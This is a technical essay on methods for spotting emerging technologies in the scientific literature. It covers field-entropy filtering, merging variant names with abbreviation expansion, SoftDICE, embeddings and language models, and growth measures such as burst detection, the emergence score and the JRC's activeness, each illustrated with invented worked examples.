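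The data on foundation models, the large pretrained systems that include language models, are detailed enough to estimate the entropy. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025, *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*) analysed papers that cite 1,629 such models and judged from the wording around each citation whether the researchers had used the model or just mentioned it. The share of publications that used one rose from 0.06% in 2016 to 1.5% in 2024. That year the share was 38% in linguistics, 19% in computer science and 4.3% in engineering, and 17 of the 23 fields had reached 1%.

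From these figures, the normalised entropy in 2024 was between 1.66 and 2.59, depending on the exact shares in the other 20 fields, out of a maximum of 3.14 for 23 fields. Foundation models were therefore spread about as widely as a term used equally in 5 to 13 fields. A filter that removed every term above half the maximum would have deleted them, while a filter set at 90% would have kept them and still removed words used equally in every field. The objection is therefore strong against a strict cut-off but weaker against a lenient one, at least while the technology is still spreading.

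The names of these technologies probably spread faster than their use. Trišović and colleagues found that counting citations overestimates the use of foundation models by 160% over five years, because many papers cite a model only as background. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) reports that researchers in most disciplines now use AI, and cites a study by Ding, Lawson and Shapira on generative AI in research. Growth was especially strong in the social sciences, psychology, education and the arts, where researchers now study AI's effects on society. A term like "generative AI" can therefore reach high entropy partly because people in many fields are writing about it.

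A horizon scanner in 2026 may not mind losing "large language model", since it is already well known. The loss matters more in a study of past trends. If the analyst calculates one entropy value for the whole period, a technology that had spread to every field by the end also disappears from the early years. Recent reference books cause the same hindsight problem.

### Rising entropy as a signal

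One reply is to look at the change in entropy over time. "Methodology" has high entropy in every year, whereas a general-purpose technology starts low and rises. For example, with invented shares for five fields:

| Term | Early shares | Late shares | Early entropy | Late entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| methodology | 10% in each | 10% in each | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| type inference | 1%, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2%, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
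| deep learning | 1%, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 30%, 10%, 5%, 5%, 1% | 0 | 1.16 |

A cut-off of 1 applied to the late period would delete both "methodology" and "deep learning". Adding an exception for terms whose entropy has risen sharply would save "deep learning". The rise is also informative because spread across fields is one of the few signs of a technology's impact that can be found in text, and most term counts measure only growth.

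However, a term's measured entropy also rises simply because the term becomes more common. If each paper counts towards a single field, one paper always gives an entropy of zero, and two papers give at most ln 2, or 0.69. If a general phrase is equally likely to appear in any of five fields, its expected entropy is 0.55 with two papers, 1.12 with five and 1.59 with 100. The measured entropy nearly triples although the phrase's true distribution stays the same. To avoid this, the analyst can draw the same number of papers from each period, say 20, calculate the entropy of each sample, and average the results over many draws. A change in the corpus's mix of fields can also distort the comparison, so Chen and colleagues hold the mix of categories fixed when they compare phrase use between two periods.

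Words with several meanings also cause false alarms. *Oil & Water?* left "ML" out of its list of AI terms because it can also stand for millilitre. If machine-learning researchers adopt an abbreviation that chemists already use, its entropy rises even though no technology has moved between the two fields.

Even a genuine rise in entropy comes fairly late. *Deep learning, deep change?* found that deep learning's spread across computing subjects became especially visible after 2012, the year of a landmark paper on computer vision. Specialists already knew about the technology by then. Rising entropy is therefore more useful for identifying known technologies that are becoming important to other fields than for finding unknown ones.

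For unknown technologies, a simpler solution is to calculate entropy only from papers published before the scan begins. Words that were already used in every field, such as "methodology", go on a fixed list of words to remove. The name of a technology that spreads later is never added to the list. Like the comparison with books, the list would remove old words with new technical meanings, such as "attention", so the scanner should apply the list to whole phrases.

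## Grouping different names for one technology

Authors usually refer to a new technology by several names, abbreviations and spellings, and software that counts words treats each version as a separate item. Most pipelines therefore include term grouping, which merges spelling variants, abbreviations and near-synonyms before looking for growth in their use. A pipeline that merges too few terms can miss a new technology because its mentions remain split, but merging too many can combine different technologies that have similar names.

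### How names change the counts

Suppose researchers use four names for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and each paper uses only one of them. With invented numbers of papers:

| Name | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| retrieval-augmented generation | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| retrieval-augmented text generation | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| retrieval-enhanced generation | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| RAG | 0 | 0 | 9 |
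| All four | 8 | 16 | 36 |

The total more than quadruples, but the oldest name barely grows, and no name ever reaches a threshold of ten papers a year. If a technology's papers are spread evenly over *m* names, it needs *m* times as many papers before any one name reaches the threshold. When the literature doubles every *d* months, the extra delay is

*d* × log₂ *m*

For four names and a doubling time of six months, that is a whole year.

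Many papers give both a technology's full name and its abbreviation. The software should count each of these papers once, because adding up the counts for the separate names would inflate the total.

The opposite mistake invents growth. Supervised learning trains a model on labelled examples, and unsupervised learning does without the labels. Suppose the software merges them:

| Name | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
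|---|---|---|---|
| supervised learning | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| unsupervised learning | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| Merged as "supervised learning" | 30 | 50 | 90 |

Supervised learning now seems to have tripled, although its count never changed.

### Expanding abbreviations

The simplest kind of grouping replaces each abbreviation with its full name. Sternfeld and colleagues do this before extracting any terms, using an algorithm that Ariel Schwartz and Marti Hearst published in 2003. It finds a short form in brackets, as in "large language models (LLMs)", then scans the preceding words from right to left to match the short form's letters. The "s" and "M" match letters in "models", and the second "L" matches "language". The first letter has to match the start of a word, here "large".

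To choose an algorithm, Sternfeld and colleagues tested four candidates on a report about language models in cyber-defence. They had already found 15 abbreviations in the report by hand.

| Method | Found | False positives | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz-Hearst | 11 | 1 | 0.04 |
| scispaCy | 11 | 4 | 8.73 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 10 | 3 | 100 |
| NLPRe | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

Schwartz-Hearst was the sensible choice, since no other method found more abbreviations and it made only one false match. But a test with 15 abbreviations is too small to measure its recall well, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 92%. Other algorithms may do better, at least on biomedical text. *Alignment-HMM-based Extraction of Abbreviations from Biomedical Text* (Movshovitz-Attias and Cohen, 2012) reported 93% recall on one data set and 91% on another.

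The bigger limitation is that the program returns only abbreviations whose definitions it finds in the text, as Schwartz notes in *ExtractAbbrev*, the code for the algorithm. Once an abbreviation is well known, many authors stop defining it, so this approach no longer counts their papers towards the full name.

A dictionary built from the whole corpus would help, because a definition in one paper could then be used to expand the same abbreviation in another. Each field should have its own dictionary, since "RAG" also stands for "recombination-activating gene" in immunology. Lower-casing creates more ambiguity because it turns GaN (gallium nitride) into "gan", the same string as the abbreviation for a generative adversarial network. But not expanding abbreviations at all is worse. Würsch and colleagues left abbreviations such as "LSTMs" unexpanded and said these made some of their results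 impossible to interpret.

### Noun stapling step by step

After expanding abbreviations, Sternfeld and colleagues group the remaining variants by spelling, a step they call noun stapling. Their similarity measure combines comparisons of characters with comparisons of whole words, and comes from *Framework for Syntactic String Similarity Measures* (Gali, Mariescu-Istodor and colleagues, 2019).

The first step compares two words by their three-letter sequences. "Model" contains "mod", "ode" and "del", and "models" contains those three plus "els". The similarity is

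sim(*a*, *b*) = 2 × (shared sequences) / (sequences in *a* + sequences in *b*)

"Model" and "models" share three sequences out of a total of seven, so their similarity is 6/7, or 0.857.

The second step calculates a soft cardinality, which estimates how many different ideas a set of words contains. Each word counts for less if the set contains others like it:

|*T*| = ∑ᵢ 1 / ∑ⱼ sim(*T*ᵢ, *T*ⱼ)

The set {dog, church} has a soft cardinality of 2, because the two words share nothing. "Dog" and "dogs" have a similarity of 0.67, so the set {dog, dogs} has a soft cardinality of 2/1.67, or 1.2.

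The third step compares two terms. The soft cardinality of their overlap is the sum of their separate values minus the value for all their words together:

|*t*₁ ∩ *t*₂| = |*t*₁| + |*t*₂| − |*t*₁ ∪ *t*₂|

The final score, SoftDICE, is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the separate values:

SoftDICE = 2|*t*₁ ∩ *t*₂| / (|*t*₁| + |*t*₂|)

The software treats two terms as the same if they score at least 0.85.

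For example, "large language model" and "large language models" each have a soft cardinality of 3. Together they contain four distinct words. "Large" and "language" count as 1 each, while "model" and "models" count as 1/1.857, or 0.54, each, giving a combined soft cardinality of 3.08. The overlap is 3 + 3 − 3.08 = 2.92, and the score is 2 × 2.92 / 6 = 0.97, so the software correctly merges the two terms.

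"Llm" and "large language model" have no three-letter sequence in common, so their combined soft cardinality, 4, equals the sum of their separate values. Both the overlap and the score are therefore zero. If the abbreviation step misses a definition, noun stapling cannot match the abbreviation to its full name.

"Logistic regression" and "linear regression" share one of their two words, and "logistic" and "linear" have no sequence in common. The score is 2 × 1 / 4 = 0.5, and the software correctly keeps these two statistical methods apart.

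The same formulas give the following results for some other pairs:

| Pair | Score | Result | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| data labelling / data labeling | 0.93 | merged | yes |
| supervised learning / unsupervised learning | 0.97 | merged | no |
| speech text / text speech | 1 | merged | no |
| llm / llms | 0.80 | apart | no |
| data annotation / data labelling | 0.50 | apart | no |

"Supervised learning" and "unsupervised learning" score as high as a singular and its plural, because "unsupervised" contains every letter sequence in "supervised". Word order also has no effect on the score. Sternfeld and colleagues' key terms include both "speech text" and "text speech", which probably come from "speech-to-text" and "text-to-speech". These are opposite conversions.

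"Data annotation" and "data labelling" are synonyms but score 0.5, the same as "logistic regression" and "linear regression". Any threshold low enough to merge the first pair would also merge the two kinds of regression.

### What happens when a name gains a word

Sternfeld and colleagues chose a similarity threshold of 0.85 after looking at example pairs at several scores. At 0.75, they found pairs of clearly different things, such as watermarking neural networks and dividing neural networks into modules. At 0.85 and above, they saw only minor variations, and they describe the threshold as conservative.

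It is less conservative for long names than for short ones. Suppose one term has *n* unrelated words and another has the same words plus one more. Their soft cardinalities are *n* and *n* + 1, and the overlap is *n*, so

SoftDICE = 2*n* / (2*n* + 1)

| Words in the shorter name | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | apart |
| 2 | 0.80 | apart |
| 3 | 0.857 | merged |
| 4 | 0.89 | merged |
| 5 | 0.91 | merged |

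The software therefore keeps "perovskite solar cell" apart from "solar cell" but merges "tandem perovskite solar cell" with "perovskite solar cell". A tandem cell stacks two light-absorbing materials to capture more of the spectrum, so someone scanning for emerging technologies would want to track it separately.

"Multimodal large language model", the name for a model that also handles images or sound, scores even higher against "large language model". "Multimodal" and "model" share the sequence "mod", which raises the score from 0.857 to about 0.90. The software merges the two names, which hides the growth of the newer technology. If the older name has 10,000 papers in both years and the newer one grows from 20 to 80, the newer name's count quadruples but the group's total grows by only 0.6%.

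This is a serious flaw in a method for finding new technologies, because researchers often name a new technology by adding a word to the name of an old one. Terms are much less likely to be wrongly grouped when one word replaces another. Two *n*-word terms that differ in one unrelated word score (*n* − 1)/*n*, which stays below 0.85 because the pipeline allows at most six words per term. For example, "graph neural network" and "convolutional neural network" score only 0.67.

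Raising the threshold to 0.92 would prevent any merger caused by an unrelated extra word within the six-word limit, while still matching most plurals of longer terms. However, it would not separate supervised from unsupervised learning, and it would miss the plurals of some short words, such as "gene". A better rule might be to merge two terms only if they have the same number of words and do not differ by a listed prefix, such as "un-" or "non-".

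### From pairs to groups

Sternfeld and colleagues turn the pairwise scores into groups with a greedy method, which never revises an earlier decision. The software ranks the key terms by frequency, starts a group with the most frequent one and adds every unassigned term that scores at least 0.85 against it. It then repeats this with the next most frequent term that has no group. Each group takes its name from the most common string of text in its terms.

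The result depends on which term comes first. Consider these three names:

1. large language model
2. multimodal large language model
3. compressed multimodal large language model

"Large language model" scores 0.90 with the multimodal model and only 0.78 with the compressed one, while the multimodal and compressed models score 0.88 with each other. If "large language model" is the most frequent name, its group includes the multimodal model but not the compressed one. If the multimodal model is the most frequent, the group includes all three. A group can therefore change from one year to the next because a different name has become the most frequent.

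The printed pseudocode also differs from the description. It checks whether a term already heads a group, when it should check whether the term already belongs to one. As written, it would make every term the head of its own group. This may just be a mistake in the write-up.

The published topics are harder to explain. One contains both "question" and "answering", which score zero against each other. Another contains "understanding" and "planning", which score 0.21. The topic "Multilingual" includes "multimodal large", which scores only 0.75 against "multilingual large" and 0.33 against "multilingual". Perhaps the team used a lower threshold for these topics or merged some groups in a step the paper doesn't describe.

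These groups affect the trends because the software assigns a triple to a topic if its subject or object matches any of the topic's key terms. A paper about models that read images could therefore count towards the growth of "Multilingual".

### Term clumping

An older approach combines several kinds of cleaning and merging. Porter and Zhang (2012), in *Text Clumping for Technical Intelligence*, call it term clumping and apply it to 5,784 records on dye-sensitized solar cells, which use a dye to absorb light. They started with 90,980 phrases and keywords and ended with 2,008. The main steps were:

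| Step | Phrases before | Phrases after |
|---|---|---|
| Removing common words and merging known variants | 90,980 | 82,701 |
| Matching similar spellings, in two passes | 82,701 | 65,379 |
| Dropping phrases found in only one record | 65,379 | 23,311 |
| Further matching and manual cleaning | 23,311 | 20,172 |
| Combining phrases that occur together | 20,172 | 8,181 |
| Keeping the phrases that best distinguish records | 8,181 | 2,008 |

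Almost half of the reduction came from dropping phrases found in only one record, which is a frequency threshold and does not group names. Porter and Zhang applied it after matching spellings so that variants could combine their counts first. Two spellings found in one record each are then kept as a single phrase with two records. Sternfeld and colleagues apply their frequency threshold before noun stapling, so each spelling of a new word has to meet it separately.

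Another of Porter and Zhang's routines combines phrases of different lengths, such as "Dye-Sensitized Solar Cells" and "Sensitized Solar Cells". This merger is reasonable because the shorter phrase usually means the same thing. It would be a mistake in a scan for solar cells that use quantum dots instead of dye, since these are also "sensitized solar cells". Software cannot tell from the spelling alone whether an extra word changes the meaning.

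The routine for combining phrases that occur together is riskier. Its developer originally wrote it for author names. If two researchers publish only with a third, it treats them as junior members of that person's team and combines them into one entry. Applied to phrases, it cut the list by 59% and helped reduce some 2,000 variants of titanium dioxide to four. But a new technique may also appear at first only in papers about an established one, and the routine could then merge the two when a horizon scanner would most want to see the new one.

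Porter and Zhang judged the results mainly by whether they looked sensible. They had no list of correct groups to check against, so the reduction from 90,980 phrases to 2,008 does not show how many of the mergers were right.

### Grouping by meaning

Embeddings can match names that are worded differently. If "data annotation" and "data labelling" have similar vectors, the software can merge them.

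Sternfeld and colleagues tested this idea with four embedding models of 22 million to 300 million parameters. They put together three sets of pairs by hand:

- synonyms, such as "data annotation" and "data labelling"
- distinct terms with similar spellings, such as "logistic regression" and "linear regression"
- unrelated terms, such as "convolutional neural network" and "sentiment analysis"

A useful model would give the synonyms high scores and the other two sets low ones. None of the four models cleanly separated the synonyms from the distinct terms. SPECTER, which was trained on scientific papers, scored almost all the synonyms above 0.80. MiniLM, the smallest model, separated synonyms from distinct terms better on average but missed more of the synonyms.

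Embedding models learn largely from the contexts in which words appear. Papers discuss logistic and linear regression in much the same contexts, so the models represent them as close in meaning although they are different methods. Rival technologies are especially likely to be wrongly grouped together because they serve the same purpose.

Sternfeld and colleagues concluded that spelling was a better basis for grouping than embeddings, partly because embeddings take more computing. But they do not report SoftDICE scores for the same pairs. On the published examples, SoftDICE does no better, since it gives both the synonyms and the two kinds of regression a score of 0.5. The test is good evidence against relying on these embeddings alone, but it does not show that spelling works better.

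Würsch and colleagues found that the similarity between two terms also depends heavily on the choice of embedding. A cosine threshold, such as the 0.85 that the trend-detection method BackTrend uses for clustering, therefore has to be set again for each embedding. A cosine similarity of 0.85 is not comparable with a SoftDICE score of 0.85.

Searches for terms similar to recent technologies with long names also gave poor results. For example, an outdated embedding might fail to separate deep-learning models for vision from those for language.

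### Clustering and standard names

An analyst using embeddings also needs a rule for forming groups. Density-based clustering forms them where many terms lie close together. In DBSCAN, which Martin Ester and colleagues published in 1996, the analyst sets a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. A term with enough neighbours within the radius becomes a core term. Core terms within the radius of each other join the same cluster, along with their neighbours, and the software labels all other terms as noise.

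With DBSCAN, nobody needs to know the number of technologies beforehand. But if a new technology has only two or three names, they may have too few neighbours to form a cluster, so DBSCAN treats them as noise. Lowering the minimum number of neighbours leads to chains instead. With the three language models, DBSCAN could link the first to the second and the second to the third, putting all three in one cluster even though the first and third score only 0.78. The greedy method avoids such chains because it compares every term with the head of the group.

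Gong and colleagues avoid competing names by using Wikipedia, which has one article title for each technology. They then cluster the articles by repeatedly joining the two closest groups. The clustering produces seven broad themes, such as biotechnology, so it sorts technologies by subject and does not merge different names for the same technology.

Wikipedia's standard names are reliable, but new technologies get them late. Gong and colleagues use embeddings from the 2018 edition and keep only articles with more than 2,500 views in each year from 2021 to 2023. This excludes technologies whose first article appeared in 2019 or later, as well as those whose articles get too few views.

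Official thesauri can also mislead. The IEEE Thesaurus, a list of engineering terms, gives "4G mobile communication" as an alternative label for "5G mobile communication". A scanner who treated these labels as synonyms would miss the arrival of 5G. For *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generating Research Topic Ontologies*, Aggarwal, Salatino and colleagues (2025) had three experts check the 608 alternative labels in a physics thesaurus. The experts accepted only 125 as true synonyms.

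### Asking a language model

A language model can judge whether two names mean the same thing, and if not, whether one is broader than the other. *Large Language Models for Scholarly Ontology Generation* (2024) defines four possible relations, in which the first topic is broader than the second, narrower, the same or none of these. For example, "haptic interface" and "haptic device" are the same, while "distributed databases" is narrower than "databases". Noun stapling can't record that one topic is narrower than another, so it can only merge "multimodal language model" with its broader term or treat the two as unconnected.

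Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models of 2.5 to 27 billion parameters on pairs from engineering, physics and biomedicine. The best F1 score was 0.73 with prompting alone and 0.935 after fine-tuning on about 5,700 labelled pairs. Training also carried over between subjects. A model fine-tuned on just 613 physics pairs scored 0.877 on biomedical ones, which is encouraging for new fields, where labelled examples are scarce.

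"Same" was the hardest relation to identify, and the most common error was to label a broader or narrower topic as the same. All five of the best models equated "nanoscale technology" with "nanotechnology", although the thesaurus lists the first as narrower. A person might well make that mistake too, but this kind of error causes new technologies to be missed because they are grouped with older ones.

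A follow-up tested five models of up to 9 billion parameters on 4,000 biomedical pairs. In *Benchmarking Resource-Efficient LLMs for Research Topic Ontology Generation in the Biomedical Field* (Aggarwal, Salatino and colleagues, 2026), the average results for the "same" relation were:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 76.9% | 23.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, with the pair in both orders | 77.1% | 36.1% |
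| Fine-tuning | 87.3% | 85.4% |

With a standard prompt, the models missed more than three-quarters of the synonyms, so most technologies with several names would still have been treated as separate technologies. Fine-tuning corrected most of these misses, but all five models still equated alitretinoin with tretinoin, a related but different compound. SoftDICE would make the same mistake, since it gives the pair a score of 0.90.

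These results probably understate what language models can do now, since the models in both studies date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than the best of late 2026. But the tests were also easier than horizon scanning in some ways, because the pairs came from established thesauri that the models may have seen in training. The name of a new technology may not be in the training data at all. Giving the model a few sentences that use each name would provide some evidence of what the name means.

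Synonyms made up a quarter of the biomedical pairs, but in a real list of terms almost every pair is unrelated. Sternfeld and colleagues' 53,337 key terms would form 1.4 billion pairs if all of them were distinct. A model that wrongly matched one unrelated pair in 10,000 would create more than 140,000 false mergers. Asking the model about every pair would also be expensive.

A cheaper method would use embeddings to shortlist pairs of terms and a language model to decide how each pair is related. SPECTER's scores were too high to be used for the final decision, but it is well suited to making the shortlist because it gave almost all synonyms more than 0.80. The language model could then merge synonyms and record narrower terms as branches of the broader one. The scanner would see both the 80 papers on multimodal models and the larger total for all language models.

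Each link between names should also have a date. If a dictionary compiled in 2024 merges names in papers from 2018, it may use connections that nobody had made at the time, which is another form of hindsight. For abbreviations, the natural date is when a paper first defined them.

The separate counts are still useful after merging, because a falling number of competing names is a sign that a technology is becoming coherent. Entropy can measure the spread over names just as it measures spread over fields. In the RAG example, the effective number of names rises from one in the first year to four in the third. It would fall to 1.5 if 91% of papers later used one name and 3% used each of the other three.

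## Measuring growth and raising a flag

After filtering and grouping, a scanner has a list of technical terms and the number of papers that mention each one in each year. Most of these terms name things researchers have used for decades. A term is emerging only if its use is rising from a low level, so the scanner needs a measure of growth and a cut-off above which the software flags a term for an analyst to read about.

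The common measures often disagree, which is easiest to see with invented data. Suppose a field publishes 10,000 papers a year, and these numbers of papers mention three terms:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ionogel | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 | 20 | 30 |
| finite element model | 300 | 315 | 331 | 347 | 365 | 383 | 402 | 422 | 443 | 465 |
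| ash cloud | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 60 | 8 | 3 | 2 |

The new technology here is the ionogel, a gel that conducts ions. Finite element models are a standard way of simulating structures, and their use grows by 5% a year. The papers on ash clouds follow a volcanic eruption in year 7.

### Compound growth

The simplest model assumes that the number of papers, *N*, grows in proportion to its current size. Javier, Masimore and colleagues (2022), in *A Bibliometric Horizon Scanning Methodology for Identifying Emerging Topics*, write this as

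d*N*/d*t* = *kN*, which gives *N* = *N*₀*e*ᵏᵗ

The rate constant *k* converts into a percentage:

annual growth = 100 (*e*ᵏ − 1)

They find *k* by fitting the curve to every year's count. For the ionogel, *k* is about 0.40, or growth of 49% a year. The usual shortcut uses only the first and last counts and gives 46%. If three papers instead of one had mentioned ionogels in year 1, the shortcut would give 29%, but the fitted rate would only fall to 48%.

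Javier and colleagues applied this to 10,000 LDA topics from about 14 million publications, patents and grants dated 2014 to 2018. The average topic grew by 3.5% a year. Blockchain grew fastest, at 106%, followed by eight topics on neural networks, image recognition and machine learning, and then perovskite solar cells at 51%. Most of these were already well known by 2018. The average topic contained nearly 1,400 documents, far more than a new technology would have.

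A topic can also grow fast without having anything to do with technology. One made up of Indonesian words from the abstracts grew by 65% a year, one on notices of corrections to papers by 36%, and one on Syrian refugees by 27%. Analysts removed these topics by hand. The team presents the ranking as a way to decide what analysts should read, which is a reasonable use.

Unlike the shortcut, the fit also gives an error estimate. Only 11% of the topics had both a good fit and a small error, partly because each curve had just five data points. A strict rule on fit would have excluded blockchain, even though its fitted curve passes close to every point. The fitted rate for the ash cloud is 11% a year, which is meaningless because the counts look nothing like an exponential curve.

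### Burst detection

In 2002 Jon Kleinberg published a method for finding sudden increases in the use of a term. Hladchenko (2026), in *Emerging and established topics in drone research*, notes that researchers have since used it widely to identify new research fronts. The method assumes that a term is always in one of two states, normal or bursting. In the normal state, the chance that a paper mentions the term is *p*₀, its average share over the whole period. In a burst, the chance is *p*₁ = *s* × *p*₀, where *s* is often 2. If *r* of a year's *d* papers mention the term, the cost of placing that year in state *i* is

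cost = −ln [C(*d*, *r*) *p*ᵢʳ (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵈ⁻ʳ]

where C(*d*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* papers from *d*. The cost is low when the state explains the count well. Entering a burst costs a further *γ* ln *n*, where *n* is the number of years and *γ* is usually 1, and leaving one is free. The software picks the sequence of states with the lowest total cost.

For a rare term in a field of constant size, with *s* = 2, labelling a year as a burst saves approximately

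0.69*r* − *m*

where *m* is the term's average number of papers per year. The ionogel averages nine, so years 8, 9 and 10 save 0.7, 4.9 and 11.8. Together that is far more than the entry cost of ln 10, or 2.3, and the method reports a burst from year 8 to year 10. The ash cloud has a burst in year 7 only. Finite element models have none, because they would need about 545 papers in a single year.

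A burst date in a retrospective study doesn't show when a scanner could have spotted the technology, since later data can move the date. If an analyst reruns the method every year, it first finds the ionogel's burst at the end of year 7 and dates its start to year 6. With all ten years of data, the method dates the start to year 8, because the later papers have raised the average.

### The emergence score

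Alan Porter, Stephen Carley and colleagues designed a score with several of the attributes of an emerging technology in mind. It divides ten years of records into three base years and seven active years, and a term must meet these conditions:

- It appears in at least seven records and at least three years.
- It has at least twice as many records in the active years as in the base years.
- It appears in less than 15% of the base-year records.
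- More than one group of authors uses it.

A term can meet the growth condition without growing, because a term with the same count every year has a ratio of 7 to 3. The 15% limit is also generous. Finite element models appear in 3.2% of the base-year papers, so they pass as novel.

The score itself therefore has to separate the terms. Apart from scaling constants, it is

score = 2*A* + *R* + *S*

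*A* compares the last three active years with the first three, *R* compares the last two years with the two before them, and *S* is the slope from the middle active year to the last. All three measures use the term's count for each year divided by the square root of the field's total for that year.

With a constant field size, the changes in the raw counts are enough to rank the terms:

| Change in papers | ionogel | finite element model | ash cloud |
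|---|---|---|---|
| Years 8–10 minus years 4–6 | +51 | +235 | +8 |
| Years 9–10 minus years 7–8 | +27 | +84 | −63 |
| Year 10 minus year 7 | +21 | +63 | −58 |

The score correctly rejects the ash cloud, whose recent trends are steeply negative. But it ranks finite element models above the ionogel on all three components, because a gain of 63 papers scores higher than a gain of 21, regardless of how many papers each topic started with. It is better suited to finding the topics that are growing the most in a field than to finding obscure ones.

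Dividing a term's count by the square root of the field's total papers is a compromise between using the raw count and using the term's share. Suppose a field grows from 10,000 to 40,000 papers a year and a term grows from 100 to 400. The term's share stays at 1%, but its scaled count doubles from 1 to 2. A term can therefore get a positive score just by growing as fast as its field.

### Maps of visibility and diffusion

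Janghyeok Yoon's method, published in 2012, considers a term's size and growth separately. *BERTrend* (2024), which presents a later method for detecting weak signals, describes its two measures. Visibility is based on how often a term occurs, and diffusion on how many documents contain it. For term *i* in period *j* of *n*, they are

visibility = (TF*ᵢⱼ* / *N*ⱼ) × [1 − *w*(*n* − *j*)]

diffusion = (DF*ᵢⱼ* / *N*ⱼ) × [1 − *w*(*n* − *j*)]

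TF is the number of mentions, DF is the number of documents that contain the term, and *N*ⱼ is the total number of documents in the period. The weight *w* makes recent periods count for more. *Detecting Emerging Technologies and their Evolution using Deep Learning* (2022) sets *w* to 0.05.

Each measure has its own map, with average frequency on the horizontal axis and growth on the vertical axis. Terms with low frequency and high growth are weak signals. A term has to fall in the same category on both maps, so a single long paper that repeats its own new word should not be enough to make that word a weak signal.

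The time weight does not change how terms rank by growth if the analyst averages growth with a geometric mean. With ten years of data, it multiplies the first year's value by 0.55 and the last year's by 1, which raises every term's growth factor by the same 6.9%. The weight does matter if the cut-off is zero growth, because a term that shrinks by 6% a year would appear to be growing.

Ebadi, Auger and Gauthier (2024), in *WISDOM*, replace words with topics. They object that Yoon's method drops signals found on only one of the maps, and that single words are hard to interpret. WISDOM groups papers by their embeddings, gives each group a label, and plots each topic's average share of the literature against its growth. The dividing lines are the mean share and zero growth:

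| | Share below the mean | Share above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Growing | weak signal | strong signal |
| Not growing | latent signal | well known but not strong |

Ebadi and colleagues tested WISDOM on 9,046 papers about underwater sensing, divided into three six-year periods from 2004 to 2021. Of the 73 topics, 18 were weak signals in at least one period. Three of these were weak signals in the final period, so their outcome is not yet known. None of the other 15 became strong in a later period, though each had at least six more years to do so.

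This is a poor result for an early-warning method, but the categories look doubtful. Thirteen topics were "well known" in all three periods, although 11 of them had fewer papers than the average topic. Four of the five strong signals had 25 papers or fewer. Deep learning for detecting underwater objects was classed as "well known" from 2004 to 2009, with only 19 papers in total. The topic shares must measure something other than the number of papers, but the paper does not explain what.

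The topics are also not very clean. One labelled "China's Military Modernization" peaked in 2015, when its top keywords were "chick", "parent" and "young". The 73 topics contain only 4,819 papers, so nearly half the corpus belongs to none of them. Similarly, when Hladchenko applied WISDOM to 65,036 articles on drones, 47% fell into the leftover group, and lowering the minimum topic size made little difference. A new technology with few papers is likely to end up in that group. Of the 468 topics, 154 were weak signals, which is more than most expert panels could assess.

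### Where the measures disagree

| Measure | ionogel | finite element model | ash cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted growth | 49% | 5% | 11%, very poor fit |
| Burst detection | years 8–10 | no burst | year 7 |
| Emergence score | positive | positive, highest | negative |
| Map with WISDOM's cut-offs | weak signal | strong signal | weak signal |

The map groups "ionogel" with "ash cloud" because both terms are rare and have higher counts in year 10 than in year 1. Fitted growth gives the most useful ranking here, especially if the analyst looks only at terms with low counts and checks the fit.

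It would have failed at the end of year 7, when the number of papers on the ash cloud had just jumped from two to 60. At that point no growth measure can tell a lasting rise from a temporary one. A scanner could require the count to rise three years in a row, which would have excluded the ash cloud and kept the ionogel. But this rule adds to the delay, even for a real technology that takes off as suddenly as the ash cloud did.

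*DRIFT*, a toolkit for tracking changes in scientific language (Sharma, Pandey and colleagues, 2021), supplements term counts with productivity, the entropy of the two-word phrases that contain a term. Productivity is high for a word that occurs in many different phrases. The toolkit labels a term as growing if both its frequency and its productivity are rising, and as consolidated if only its frequency is. For example, "ionogel" might be acquiring phrases such as "ionogel sensor" and "ionogel battery" while the vocabulary around finite element models stays the same. With only a few papers, though, productivity rises with the count, as field entropy does.

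### The Joint Research Centre's procedure

The JRC uses a simpler growth measure and relies more on people. The 221 signals in its *Weak signals in science and technologies 2024* come from scientific publications and patents.

Eulaerts and colleagues describe the procedure. Software builds a dictionary of words, phrases and acronyms from the titles, abstracts and keywords of about 11 million Scopus publications from 2015 to 2021. It merges variants, then searches Scopus for each entry and collects the matching publications since 1996. It sorts these sets by "activeness":

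activeness = documents from 2021–2023 / documents from 1996–2023

Sets with high activeness are "raw" weak signals. A term with the same number of papers every year would score 3/28, or 11%. The ionogel scores 71% if the ten years in the example are its whole history, compared with 35% for finite element models and 16% for the ash cloud.

At the end of year 7, however, the ash cloud would have scored 94% and the ionogel 73%. A word coined in the last three years always scores 100%, even if it is a typing error in a single paper. The JRC therefore needs strong filters. It removes sets that are too small, though it does not state the minimum size, and staff reject spelling mistakes by hand. Another filter measures "semantic compactness", or how similar the documents in a set are in meaning, to catch sets whose papers have little in common except the name of a conference.

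Staff then rewrite the search queries for the promising signals to find more of the relevant documents, and they add patents and EU-funded research projects. This often shows that a signal is an old technology with a new name. Finally, an algorithm groups the signals by theme, and staff check the resulting 12 clusters. Eulaerts and colleagues call the rewriting tedious but see it as an unavoidable result of using a sensitive method. They do not report how many raw signals the manual steps removed, so readers can't tell how much of the list's quality comes from the software.

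The JRC also reports each signal's persistence, the number of years over which its documents appeared. In advanced materials and manufacturing, this averages about ten years. Reconfigurable intelligent surfaces, which steer radio waves, have a persistence of more than 20 years and an activeness of 95%. At a steady growth rate, the number of papers would have had to nearly triple every year to reach that activeness, so the field must have been almost dormant until recently. However, one early paper that used the same phrase for something else can add a decade to a signal's persistence.

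The dates in the procedure limit how early it can detect a technology. Because the dictionary stops in 2021, a name coined in 2022 could not enter it, however fast the name spread. The report also gives both June and December 2023 as the end date for the Scopus data. If June is right, the "last three years" cover only two and a half.

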